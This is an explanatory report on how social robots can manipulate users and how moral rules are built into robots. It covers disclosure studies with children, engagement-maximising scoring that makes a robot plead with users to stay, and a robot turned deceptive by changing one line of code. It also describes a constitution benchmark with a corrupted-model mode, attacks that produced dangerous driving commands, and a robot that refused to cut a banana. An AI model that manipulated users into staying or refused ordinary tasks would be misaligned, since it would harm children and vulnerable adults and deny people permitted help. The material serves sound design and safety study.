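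Disclosure is the easiest measure to implement, because the rest of the robot can stay as it is. Users learn from the robot, its packaging or a person nearby that it is a machine, what it can do and what it is for. Disclosure counters influence that depends on a false belief. A child who stays because she thinks the robot will be lonely has less reason to stay once she knows that it can't feel lonely.

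Children may still believe a robot has a mind after being told it is a machine. *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier attempts to change this belief, which had little effect. Children who watched someone program a robot and heard how it worked still credited it with feelings and free will. Introducing a robot as a machine instead of a friend did not change what children said about its mind. *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, which tested such introductions before a ten-minute game, found only subtle differences in where young children looked.

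Van Straten and colleagues suspected that these explanations covered the wrong subject, since a child can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind. They therefore tested the effect of telling children that a robot has no mind. Each of 144 Dutch children aged eight or nine spent about 12 minutes with a Nao robot, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. Nao said the same things to every child, but an adult interrupted 14 times and gave each half of the children different information. After the story, for example, the adult told one half something about dragons and wizards, and told the other half that the story was already in Nao's computer and that robots can say only what is in their computer.

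The informed children rated Nao as much less alive than the other children did (1.79 against 2.95 on a five-point scale) and trusted it less, but they felt just as close to it. This is a mixed result for preventing manipulation, because closeness probably makes it hard for a child to say goodbye, while lower trust may protect the child from a robot's bad advice.

Later experiments gave mixed results. Van Straten, Peter and Kühne told some of 168 children beforehand that a person was operating the robot. Those children saw it as less autonomous and less humanlike, but their closeness and trust did not change. In *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told children aged eight to ten that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities, and both closeness and trust fell. The earlier team had chosen to have an adult explain, partly because a robot that describes its own limits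 seems to have self-knowledge. The message may work better when it comes from the robot, but the second experiment, with 276 children, was also much larger and so better able to detect a small effect.

All three experiments measured what children believed and felt, but none measured whether an informed child finds it easier to refuse a request or walk away.

Berzuk and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave adults menial tasks and told them they could quit at any time. When participants tried to quit, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Some said they obeyed because they believed a robot could not respond to anything unexpected, so arguing was pointless. For these people, knowing that they were dealing with a machine was a reason to give in. A robot that tells people it is only a machine may therefore also need to tell them that it will accept a refusal.

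*Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2023) recommends disclosing the intentions of the people behind a system as well as the fact that it is a machine.

### Leaving features out

Designers can instead remove the features that influence users. This protects even people who would not understand a disclosure or would forget it, but someone must decide which features are harmful.

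Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell argued in 2019 that cuteness may be a dark pattern, a design feature that pushes users towards actions they would not otherwise choose. As Alberts and colleagues summarise the argument, a home robot's cute looks create a powerful bond of affection, which hides the robot's intrusions on privacy. Cuteness also puts the owner in the role of a carer, who feels in charge of the small, childlike robot and may overlook how much it influences her.

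The robots that prompted this argument recognised the faces and voices of family and friends and learned from each interaction, according to The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming*. An owner who would never allow a bare camera in her bedroom might well accept one built into a cute robot. Ryan Calo made a similar point about the newest home robots in an opinion piece, writing that the trouble with any technology in the home, cute or not, is that "someone else designed and controls it" (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Human vulnerability to 'cuteness' could open door for robots, Co-Director opines*, 2026).

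Lacey and Caudwell's argument is about cuteness combined with data collection. A plush toy with no camera or network connection, like Purrble, has no data collection for its cuteness to hide. A designer who takes their argument seriously could therefore keep a robot's big eyes and leave out the camera, or store its pictures only on the robot. That would deal with privacy, but a cute robot could still use its owner's protective feelings to sell her something.

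Alberts and colleagues offer a way to sort a much wider range of features. They asked 80 smartphone users about automated systems that had spoken to them in ways they disliked, and 11 of these users then kept diaries of annoying notifications for up to a week. The examples show which tactics people recognise and resent, but because most come from phones and self-checkout machines, they don't show how well the tactics would work if a robot used them.

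Some of the examples were what Alberts and colleagues call social dark patterns. In these, a system uses social cues to stir up an emotion or give a false impression of what it is. This steers people in ways, or towards goals, that they do not know about or have not agreed to. One participant complained of apps that claim to be "sorry to see me go". The systems also nagged, fussed over users like a worried parent, or made passive-aggressive remarks.

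Other examples were social anti-patterns, in which a friendly or helpful feature goes wrong because its designers did not foresee the situation. On the day a man first climbed a mountain, a fitness app told him he had reached 73% of his step goal. Another app suggested ordering alcohol, at three in the afternoon, to a person who used to drink more than they liked. These messages hurt or annoyed people without exploiting any belief that the app had feelings.

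The distinction between mistakes and dark patterns matters because the remedies can conflict. A robot that mentions a woman's bladder tablets in front of her visitors needs more information about its surroundings. But if a robot looks hurt when she ignores it, more information about her would only make it better at manipulating her. A mistake can also become a dark pattern, for example if a company discovers that a clumsy farewell keeps children playing and decides to leave it in.

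Removing features works best when designers can list them. They can delete a frightened face from a robot's set of expressions and be sure it will not appear. But they cannot list everything a language model might say, since it can express the same reproach in thousands of ways. Some pleas will probably get through even with instructions, filters and tests.

### What the software maximises

A robot may also learn to plead because pleading scores well. The following example is invented. A robot chooses its parting words by giving each phrase a score:

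score = benefit to the user + *w* × extra minutes of use

The number *w* sets how much a minute of use counts toward the score. "Good night" has a benefit of 5 and adds no minutes, so it always scores 5. "Don't go yet" has a benefit of 3, because the user loses some sleep, but it adds 10 minutes, so it scores 3 + 10*w*.

| *w* | "Good night" | "Don't go yet" | The robot says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | "Good night" |
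| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | "Good night" |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5 | Either (a tie) |
| 0.3 | 5 | 6 | "Don't go yet" |

The robot's choice flips when *w* passes 0.2, which can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the makers of a language-teaching robot set *w* at 0.25 because pupils who practise longer learn more. That reason is sensible during a lesson, but the robot still uses the same formula at bedtime, which no one on the team has considered.

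The tipping point equals the benefit lost divided by the minutes gained, here 2/10, or 0.2. If the robot finds a plea that keeps people for 20 extra minutes with the same loss of benefit, the tipping point falls to 0.1. A weight that was safe when the robot went on sale can therefore become unsafe as the robot gets more persuasive, even if nobody changes it.

The obvious remedy is to set *w* to zero. Ethical guidelines from China's science ministry suggest a similar approach. They say that longer use and stronger emotional bonds should not be goals when developing companion robots, according to a December 2026 report by Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site.

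Minutes can still affect the score through the estimate of benefit, because a company cannot observe benefit directly. If it assumes that people stay when they are enjoying themselves and adds 0.3 points of estimated benefit for each extra minute, "Don't go yet" scores 6 even when *w* is zero. This is a bad assumption, because De Freitas and colleagues found that people also stay to argue with an app that has annoyed them.

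It would be safer to keep goodbyes out of the score. Once a user says she is leaving, the software could discard every reply that asks her to stay and score only the rest. This depends on recognising a goodbye, which is easy when the user says "I have to go" and harder when a child simply turns round. The filter may also miss clingy phrases that a language model has picked up from human writing. Outsiders cannot see the weights, but they can say goodbye to the robot a hundred times in different words and count how often it asks a question, offers a new game or looks distressed.

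### Consent

Berzuk and colleagues think that explaining all this to users and letting them decide may not be enough, because informed people may still be unable to resist manipulation. Social robots trigger reactions that people have to living things, and knowing the facts does not stop these reactions. People likewise form attachments to film characters they know do not exist.

Berzuk and colleagues, who include legal scholars, compare dealing with a robot to several legal situations. A contract requires a "meeting of the minds", meaning that both sides understand the essence of what they are agreeing to. Courts presume that people who meet face to face can judge whom they are dealing with. A robot undermines that presumption because its face and voice give a poor idea of what it records and computes.

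Medicine sets a higher standard for consent, requiring patients to understand a procedure before agreeing to it. Consent to a "tissue removal" falls short of that standard if the patient doesn't realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. A parent who accepts a robot's terms of use may understand just as little, and usually has to accept them as they are or do without the robot.

A business that serves alcohol profits from drinking, which lowers customers' inhibitions and puts them at risk, so the law requires the business to take steps to keep them safe. Berzuk and colleagues suggest that a company that uses a robot's sociability to lower people's guard should have a similar responsibility. On this view, a signature at the time of sale would not release the company from its duties later.

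They derive two goals for designers. The first is congruence, meaning that a robot's appearance should match its abilities and the user's understanding should match the facts. For instance, a robot that closes its eyes should stop filming. They accept that every social robot creates some mismatch, and advise designers to confine it to matters with little bearing on the decision to use the robot. The second goal is autonomy. Much influence may be harmless, but designers should avoid any that compromises people's decision whether to interact with the robot.

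Berzuk and colleagues test these goals against a study in which an autistic child spent about 15 minutes with a Nao robot. He showed fewer autistic behaviours than in class and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. His parents could learn how the robot works, but he would probably find it much harder to understand. The robot was also meant to change his behaviour, so a rule against influencing him would defeat its purpose. They conclude that someone must carefully monitor how far the influence goes.

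The argument is a convincing warning against relying on consent forms, but it does not show that informed people are helpless. Slightly more than half the people in the menial-task study stopped, and disclosure lowered children's trust in two of the three Dutch experiments. Consent would also mean more if the company asked again after a month, when the owner has some idea of what living with the robot is like.

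### A way to switch off or leave

Users should be able to withdraw their consent to a robot's emotional behaviour. One participant in the study by Alberts and colleagues pointed out that you can at least discuss the problem with a friend who annoys you, but you cannot tell an app "please just remind me and that's enough". A switch that turns off a robot's emotional behaviour would give users that option. The robot would still remind the man about his tablets, but it would not make a sad face or claim to be worried. According to Dagens PS, China's industry ministry wants its planned standard for humanoid robots to require such a switch, which must work with a single press. The standard would also require a user's active consent to intimate touch.

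The switch blocks emotional appeals, but only for people who use it. A five-year-old who believes that her robot loves her is unlikely to use it, and a person with dementia may not know that it exists. For such users, the default setting matters more than the switch. The switch also would not stop a robot from using what it remembers about someone to choose the moment when that person is most likely to agree.

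People may also find it unpleasant to switch off the whole robot, even when it makes no protest. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes while a faceless industrial robot arm moved as though it were following their work. Each student then pressed the power switch. For half of them, the motors all cut out at once and the arm collapsed, which 17 of the 20 described in terms such as "dying". For the other half, the arm first folded slowly inwards, and 17 of the 20 described this neutrally, often as going to sleep.

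A gentle shutdown therefore spares people some distress, but it could also make the robot harder to switch off next time. The students who saw the arm fold up rated it as more likeable, more intelligent and more alive, though a study of a single shutdown cannot show whether this would make them reluctant to switch it off again. Some students said the arm had returned to its place, and a designer could aim for that impression with a movement that looks like parking instead of falling asleep. The result also shows a limit to what designers can achieve by leaving features out, because this robot had hardly any to remove.

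### When the company closes

Sometimes the company that makes a robot ends the user's relationship with it. Moxie was a companion robot for children aged five to ten. Its maker, Embodied, wrote in *Social and Emotional Skills Training with Embodied Moxie* (2020) that the robot had to react quickly "to gain rapport and trust". In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn. It expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

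Moxie cost $799. International Business Times' *Children Forced To Bid Farewell To Beloved AI Robot Friend* reports that Embodied said it could give refunds only to people who had bought one in the previous 30 days. The robot could process sights and sounds by itself, but its conversations and games needed a constant connection to the company's servers. Parents posted videos of their children crying, and Embodied supplied a letter to help parents explain what was happening.

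A group of former engineers then produced OpenMoxie, software that lets a family run the robot from a computer at home. The robot first had to download an update before the old servers shut down on 30 January 2025, so a Moxie that stayed unplugged that winter could no longer be switched over. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* told owners to follow the instructions carefully, offered no customer support and referred them to an internet forum. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *I don't Want You to Die*, dismiss OpenMoxie as damage control that was too technical for most families and came too late. That is harsh on the engineers, who rescued some of the robots after their employer had run out of money, but it is fair to criticise Embodied for not making such a plan earlier, when it still had money.

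Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children reacting to the closure. The participants split almost evenly over whether the service should be required to continue, with many undecided. Opponents said that a bankrupt company cannot pay for servers, that the attachment was unhealthy, or that children have to learn about loss. Supporters mostly asked for a robot that does not depend on its maker. One participant found it insane that the company had built a companion that more or less simulates death.

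Yang and colleagues derive several requirements from such answers. A companion robot should still offer basic conversation, play and stored memories when it is offline, and a fuller service when it is connected. Before selling it, the company should arrange insurance, set money aside with a third party or document how it would hand over the service. Parents should see signs of growing attachment, such as how often the child uses the robot and how she talks about it. Moxie already came with an app that gave parents figures on their child's use, so figures alone will not prepare a family for the end of the service.

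Setting money aside in advance answers the objection about bankruptcy. The objection about unhealthy attachment is a reason to make the ending gradual, and one parent in the survey suggested a managed phase-out with access to a counsellor. An exit plan must also cover the child's data. The planned Chinese standard would require makers to destroy personal data irrecoverably when a robot is scrapped. But the robot's memories are part of what makes it a particular child's friend. Keeping them on the robot and deleting the company's copies would protect the child's privacy while preserving the friendship.

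One survey participant suggested that customers could pay $10 a month to keep the robot working, but this proposal needs particular care. If customers agree to the fee before buying the robot, it is an ordinary subscription. But if a struggling company first asks for the fee two years later, when a child loves the robot, the robot becomes the toy with expensive needs that Boden and colleagues warned about, whether or not the company really needs the money.

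### Whether the limits spoil the robot

Many people who build robots for care and teaching would object that these measures remove the features that make the robots effective. The roboticist Brian Scassellati told The Next Web (2018) that his team makes educational robots cute on purpose, to get children past the question of whether to play with them. A weight-loss coach likewise cannot help patients who ignore it. When Catalia Health came to collect its robot coaches after two months in patients' homes, people had named the robots, given them hats, and did not want to part with them.

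The objection is sound against a ban on all charm, and some users share it. Participants in workshops held by Alberts and colleagues generally wanted machines to behave like machines, but one group thought a human manner suited an old person's companion better, and that a casual, friendly tone was right for a young child's tutor. A designer can still keep a cute face that helps a lesson begin while removing a sad face that stops it ending, and can measure any loss in learning by comparing how much children learn with each version.

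Showing emotion can also reduce trust in a robot. In *The Emotional Dilemma* (2023), a robot that showed emotions made people more anxious than one that did not, and their negative feelings reduced their trust. Honesty about a robot's lack of feelings does not always make it less appealing. The children who heard from an adult that Nao had no feelings felt as close to it as the others did.

The difficult cases are robots whose job is to keep people going. An exercise coach that accepts every "I've had enough" is a poor coach, and a patient recovering from a stroke may need to hear "two more minutes". Alberts and colleagues do not count a technique as a dark pattern if people deliberately use it to keep to their own goals. The patient could therefore agree beforehand on twenty minutes of exercise and on how hard the robot may push. The robot could then urge him on until the twenty minutes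 are up, though he could stop it at any time, and afterwards it would have to let him go without comment.

This works less well when someone else sets the goal. A child rarely chooses her own reading target, and a man who refuses his medication has not agreed to the goal of taking it.

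## How moral choices are programmed into robots

A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine was among the first machines with a moral principle in its software. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, designed it to decide what to do when a patient refuses a dose. Years later, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) still knew of only one other group, Winfield's own, that had given real robots even limited moral principles. Language models have since made it easy to give a robot moral rules, because a designer can write them in plain English, but it is still hard to predict what the robot will do with them.

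### Weighing duties

The Andersons' method builds on the work of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that any of them may give way to a stronger one. Ross left people to judge by intuition which duty is stronger in a given case. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) instead used machine learning to extract a rule from cases in which ethicists agree on the answer.

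Their program, MedEthEx, advised health workers whose patient, a competent adult, had refused a treatment. The worker could either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The program scored both actions on three duties:

- Preventing harm: an action scores −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that someone could have prevented, and +2 if it will probably prevent such harm.
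- Doing good: an action scores −2 if the other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly, and +2 if this one probably will.
- Respecting autonomy: trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the decision is fully the patient's own, and +1 if it is not.

A decision is not fully the patient's own if he misunderstands his situation, if he makes it under pressure from other people or a lack of money, or if it comes from something like pain or an irrational fear.

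The team trained the program on four cases. In two, the worker should accept the patient's refusal. One patient, because of long-standing religious beliefs, refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Another refuses a drug because of a false rumour, but little is at stake because the drug would only ease some symptoms of a passing virus. In the other two cases, the worker should try again. One involves a cancer patient who has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The other involves a depressed man who refuses simple surgery on a facial growth that has damaged his career and social life.

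For each case, the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. It then looks for minimum differences that all four right answers meet and none of the wrong answers do. (The wrong answers are the same four pairs with the actions swapped.) It found four conditions, and one action is preferable to another if it meets any of them:

| Condition | Lead in preventing harm | Lead in doing good | Lead in respecting autonomy |
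|---|---|---|---|
| A | Any | Any | At least 3 |
| B | At least −1 | At least −3 | At least −1 |
| C | At least 1 | Any | At least −2 |
| D | Any | At least 3 | At least −2 |

The worker should try again if the refusal is not fully the patient's own and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of much good. Four training cases were enough to determine the right answer in all 18 cases possible on these scales.

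Suppose the man's tablets are for blood pressure. Missing them will probably do him some harm, but taking them won't make his days more pleasant. He refuses them because he has heard a false rumour that they are dangerous. Trying again scores +1 for harm, 0 for good and −1 for autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −1, 0 and +1. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives 2, 0 and −2. These differences meet condition C, so the answer is to try again.

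Now suppose he knows all the facts and would simply rather take the risk. Accepting scores +2 for autonomy instead of +1, and the differences in favour of trying again become 2, 0 and −3, which meet none of the conditions. The differences in favour of accepting are −2, 0 and 3, which meet condition A. A change of one point has reversed the decision, and that point depends on the man's state of mind. With MedEthEx, the health worker who answered the program's questions could judge this, but a robot alone with the man has nobody to ask.

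*Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010) describes how the Andersons put the rule they had learned into a Nao robot. The robot can find the patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and e-mail an overseer, usually a doctor. The doctor enters in advance when the dose is due, how much harm a missed dose could do and how long that harm takes to develop. The doctor also enters how much good the medicine could do and how soon the patient would lose that benefit if the dose were late. The robot's scores then change over time. It reminds the patient once a reminder is preferable to silence, and it e-mails the doctor only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

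A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the harm from a missed dose rises evenly from 0 to 2 over eight hours, and the medicine has no other benefit. Telling the doctor scores −1 for autonomy, and keeping quiet scores +1. After two hours the harm has reached 0.5, so telling the doctor scores +0.5 for preventing harm and keeping quiet scores −0.5. The lead is now 1, which is enough for condition C, so the robot sends its e-mail. If the same harm took 24 hours to develop, the robot would wait six hours.

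This is a sensible way to decide how long to leave the man alone, but it depends on a doctor who can estimate the harm in advance. It also assumes that the patient is a competent adult, so it can't help if nobody knows whether dementia has made him forget what the tablets are for. His request that the robot not report him counts only through the general penalty for overriding his wishes.

### Ethicists as teachers

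The rule can be only as good as the verdicts it comes from. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that the Andersons copy ethicists' intuitions, which are no more reliable than anyone else's. Their evidence is indirect because, as they admit, the research review they cite examined whether ethicists act on their beliefs, not the quality of their intuitions.

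They also think the scores misrepresent autonomy. In their example, a company has a manager jailed on false testimony, which benefits ten thousand shareholders. They argue that to forbid this, the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001, but only at −2 if there were one shareholder. However, the system doesn't add up its scores. Under condition A, the action with a large enough lead in autonomy is chosen whatever the other scores are. But they are right that scoring autonomy between −2 and +2 does not explain what it is or why it should count for so much.

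Hooker and Kim would derive rules from consistency instead. They argue that a robot violates someone's autonomy if it interferes with a plan for which that person has coherent reasons. Pulling a woman out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed is no violation, because her plan was to cross when no car was coming. Interference is also no violation if the person has given informed consent to it. For example, a robot may call a nurse after a man misses two doses if he agreed to this last month. Asking for consent in advance is useful to a designer whichever theory is right, because it is much easier than scoring a man's state of mind when he refuses a dose.

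The Andersons later built GenEth, a program that asks an ethicist about one case after another. If the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the program points out the contradiction, and the ethicist must either name a relevant difference or use a finer scale. In a test reported in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), five ethicists answered 28 questions about medicine reminders, refused treatments, search and rescue, and driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85%, and even this is too high because most of the questions repeated cases used in training.

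The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, although a majority agreed with the program's answer to every question. The Andersons believe machines should not make decisions where ethicists really disagree. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later used the approach in both a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

### Simulating consequences

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol gave its robots a way to predict harm instead of a list of duties. Each robot contains a simulation of itself and its surroundings. According to Robohub's *Ethical robots: some technical and ethical challenges*, the robot tries each possible next action in the simulation and blocks those that prove unsafe. Its ordinary controller then picks from the rest. Winfield argues that this design is surprisingly easy to extend from the robot's own safety to the safety of people nearby.

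In 2014, Winfield, Blum and Liu tested the extension in *Towards an ethical robot*, using a second robot to stand in for a person. The stand-in headed for a hole. According to the electronics magazine Elektor, the first robot could move ahead to the left to reach its own destination, or ahead to the right to block the stand-in's path. It moved to the right because the designers had added a rule that saving the stand-in takes precedence over everything else, including the robot's own safety. Winfield and colleagues write that the robot "can sometimes choose actions that compromise its own safety" to protect another.

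The robot did worse when two stand-ins were in danger. In some trials it hesitated for so long that it saved neither, probably because it kept recalculating its best action and the rule didn't require it to finish a rescue it had begun. For example, the robot might set off towards the stand-in on its left, then turn round because the one on the right looks slightly easier to save. By then, the one on the left looks easier again. A designer could prevent this by adding a small bonus for the rescue already under way, so that the robot would change course only for a clear improvement. Neither "save people first" nor Asimov's first law includes such a provision, because people rarely need to be told to finish a rescue they have started.

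In *On internal models part 2*, Winfield (2014) says he is not claiming that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical in a formal sense, but he argues that even "minimally ethical" robots could be useful.

This method lets a computer check the robot's decision process, an advantage for anyone who must approve a robot for sale. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), by Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, applies model checking, a technique that examines every state a program can reach, to a working model of that process. The check confirmed that the model always chooses an action that keeps people safe if there is one. It did not establish that a real robot's sensors would detect a person in time, or that its simulation would predict the person's movements correctly.

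Dennis and colleagues' model ranks individuals first and outcomes second, and somebody outside the system has to supply the ranking. They think the model is too simple for many situations in the home, particularly when privacy conflicts with the need to report something, as it does in the man's case. The simulation would also be much harder to build. A robot can extrapolate the path of something rolling towards a hole, but to predict what the man will do after a nurse telephones, it would have to know whether he will be grateful or so angry that he stops taking any of his medicines.

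### Changing one line of code

A robot that can predict what is good for someone can also predict what is bad for her. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrates this with two Nao robots, one playing a person and the other her assistant. Two marked positions on the floor served as answer buttons, and only the assistant had the correct answer.

About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It judged from the person's direction of movement which button she was heading for, and it assumed that she would follow if it pointed. It then scored each predicted outcome with this formula, in which *d* is the distance at which somebody ends up from the wrong button:

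score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

A person who ends up on the wrong button (*d* = 0) scores about 0.08, and one who ends up a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant took the highest-scoring action, provided that the best and worst scores differed by more than 0.2.

In the helpful version, only the person's score counted. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that determined whose score the assistant should raise or lower.

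| Version | What the robot maximises | Person heads for the wrong button | Person heads for the right button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The person's score | It points to the right one | It does not interfere |
| Competitive | Its own score | It goes to the right one itself | It goes to the right one itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the person's score | It does nothing | It points to the wrong one |

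The result is partly arithmetic, since putting a minus sign in front of any goal reverses it. The experiment is still instructive because nothing else in the machine had to change. All three versions worked equally well with the same ability to read the person's intentions and the same assumption that she trusts the robot. That trust was programmed in, and a real person might stop following the robot after losing a few times. But the behavior of the participants who followed a robot through smoke after watching it get lost suggests that some people would not stop soon enough.

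Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that work on ethical robots necessarily makes unethical ones easier to build. A company could make a companion robot unethical just by giving more weight to minutes of use, a less dramatic change than reversing a sign in its code.

They consider a technical safeguard in which a secure server must confirm a robot's ethical rules, and the robot shuts down if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker and conclude that prevention needs legislation. The server check could still catch some cases, such as a reseller who tampers with the robot, but it would not stop a manufacturer that registers the harmful rules itself.

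### Written rules for language models

Roboticists told an interviewer in 2009 that they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws are in English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that English is no longer an obstacle. Their team at Google DeepMind gives a language model a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that the software inserts before each request.

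People can write such a list themselves, but the team also had AI models generate rules from realistic situations:

1. A model that can interpret images looks at an ordinary picture from a home or office and proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot.
2. An image generator makes the change.
3. The first model invents jobs that a robot might be doing in the scene. It writes good and bad instructions for each job, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. A picture with an added chainsaw led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.
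4. Software merges thousands of rules into a shorter list, leaving out those that repeat others or raise ethical conflicts.
5. A model looks for situations in which a rule gives the wrong result, and amends the rule. Asimov's first law, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amendment tells the robot to minimise harm.
6. People review the list and change what they disagree with.

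When the robot receives an instruction, the model checks it against the constitution, using the camera picture and a description of the robot's job. In one test, a robot chef received an instruction to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model flagged this as a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning the stove off first.

The team's benchmark, ASIMOV, measures how often such answers match people's judgements of what is desirable. The part used for evaluation contains 2,273 actions or instructions in 310 situations. These come from altered pictures, descriptions of real injuries treated in American hospitals, science fiction and moral dilemmas. Sermanet and colleagues also ran the test in an adversarial mode, telling the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. This imitates a robot whose model someone has corrupted. The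 results below are for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
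| 128 rules based on pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The team's figure of 84.3% is an average of the two modes. In normal use, the winning constitution improved on no constitution by only about four points, and even this overstates the benefit, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The short appeal to a good person did slightly better than the winning constitution in normal use, despite being much shorter. Long constitutions are mainly useful when something has gone wrong with the model, because a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" keeps its meaning even if the model's idea of goodness is inverted.

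In normal mode, the winner still disagreed with people about one time in eight. People differ about what is desirable, so not every disagreement is a mistake, but a robot making hundreds of such judgements a day would often surprise its owner. Amendments did not reliably help. Ten rounds raised the average for one set of 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 81.3%, but lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

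The team also had the model judge instructions live on a video call. It allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife but objected when a hand lay on the board in place of the banana. Another time, it forbade cutting the banana because it classed the fruit as a fragile item. It also objected to cutting an egg, under a rule against harming living things. Sermanet and colleagues count the refusal over the banana as a failure of common sense, but not the one over the egg, since some people think it wrong to use animals for food.

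### What a constitution would do for a companion

Most of the benchmark concerns physical danger, so it provides little evidence of how a constitution would work in a robot that mainly talks. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to respect people's privacy and also to seek assistance if a situation becomes unsafe. Both rules apply to the man who skips his tablets and wants nobody to know. The constitution begins by giving priority to people's "safety and well-being", but this does not resolve the conflict, because a man's well-being may include making his own decisions in his own home. The model would have to interpret the rules, and different models might do so differently. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their constitutions may contain conflicts and need common sense to apply.

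A constitution based on science fiction forbids actions that are "harmful, manipulative, or disrespectful". This rule could protect a child from a robot that looks frightened when she wants to leave, but only if the model classifies the frightened face as manipulative. A rule against a specific behaviour, such as asking the user to stay after a goodbye, does not depend on that classification.

Any check against a constitution must also cover what the robot does on its own initiative. In the benchmark, the model judges written actions and instructions, but the Miko 3 robot made a scared face without being told to. Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check the robot's actions and replies to the user before they take effect. They did not build the whole system, but they tested part of it on seven recorded cases in which attackers had made a model give dangerous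 driving commands. With some of the constitutions, a second model caught all seven.

The second model also caught all seven without any constitution when it was instructed to reason step by step and reminded that the situation was real. Without those instructions it caught five. Seven cases are too few to rank the constitutions, but they suggest that much of the benefit comes from having a second model check the command, with or without a constitution. The makers of a companion robot could do the same for speech, with one model writing the reply and another, which takes no part in the conversation, checking it for pleas and false claims.

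### Negotiating between people's priorities

A robot in a shopping centre or care home often faces two people who want different things. RobEthiChor (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) is a system that lets two robots, each acting for one user, settle conflicts between their users. If both robots need the same lift, they negotiate based on what their users consider ethically important. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to a single robot that one person interrupts while it is helping another. The robot negotiates internally, representing each person in turn.

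Users state their priorities in an app by ranking considerations from 1 to 5. In the example that Reichert and colleagues use, the robot is taking Alice, who has a small child and an urgent need, to a bathroom. Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks the way to the pharmacy. Three of their rankings matter here:

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
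| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |

The interrupting person's side makes the first offer, and each offer reveals one more fact about the person making it. The other side accepts only if the facts revealed so far are worth more, by its own rankings, than all the facts in its own favour. The robot begins for Bob by revealing that he is elderly. This is worth 2 in Alice's rankings, while her own circumstances are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so the robot rejects the offer on her behalf. It then makes a counter-offer for Alice by revealing that she has a small child. This is worth 5 in Bob's rankings, while his age is worth 4, so the robot accepts for him and carries on to the bathroom.

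One advantage of this over a fixed list of priorities is that Bob has to wait because of his own values. However, the order in which the robot reveals facts can change how it reaches the answer. If it had revealed Alice's urgency first, Bob's side would have compared 3 with 4 and refused. Bob has nothing more to reveal, so under the published formula the negotiation would have ended without agreement, and the robot would have followed a built-in rule such as first come, first served. Alice would still have won, but the explanation to Bob would have been quite different.

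Adding up the ranks causes another problem. Alice gives people with health conditions her highest rank, 5. But someone with a small child and a fear of crowds scores 4 + 3 = 7 by her rankings, and so would go ahead of someone who is ill. Reichert and colleagues let real emergencies override the negotiation, which handles the worst cases. The system also rewards selfishness. An elderly user who gives elderly people a 5 and everyone else a 1 will seldom accept another person's offer, while more generous users will often accept his. The designers guard against some false claims, for example by having the robot scan the boarding pass of someone who says he is about to miss a flight, but they leave fully strategic users to future work.

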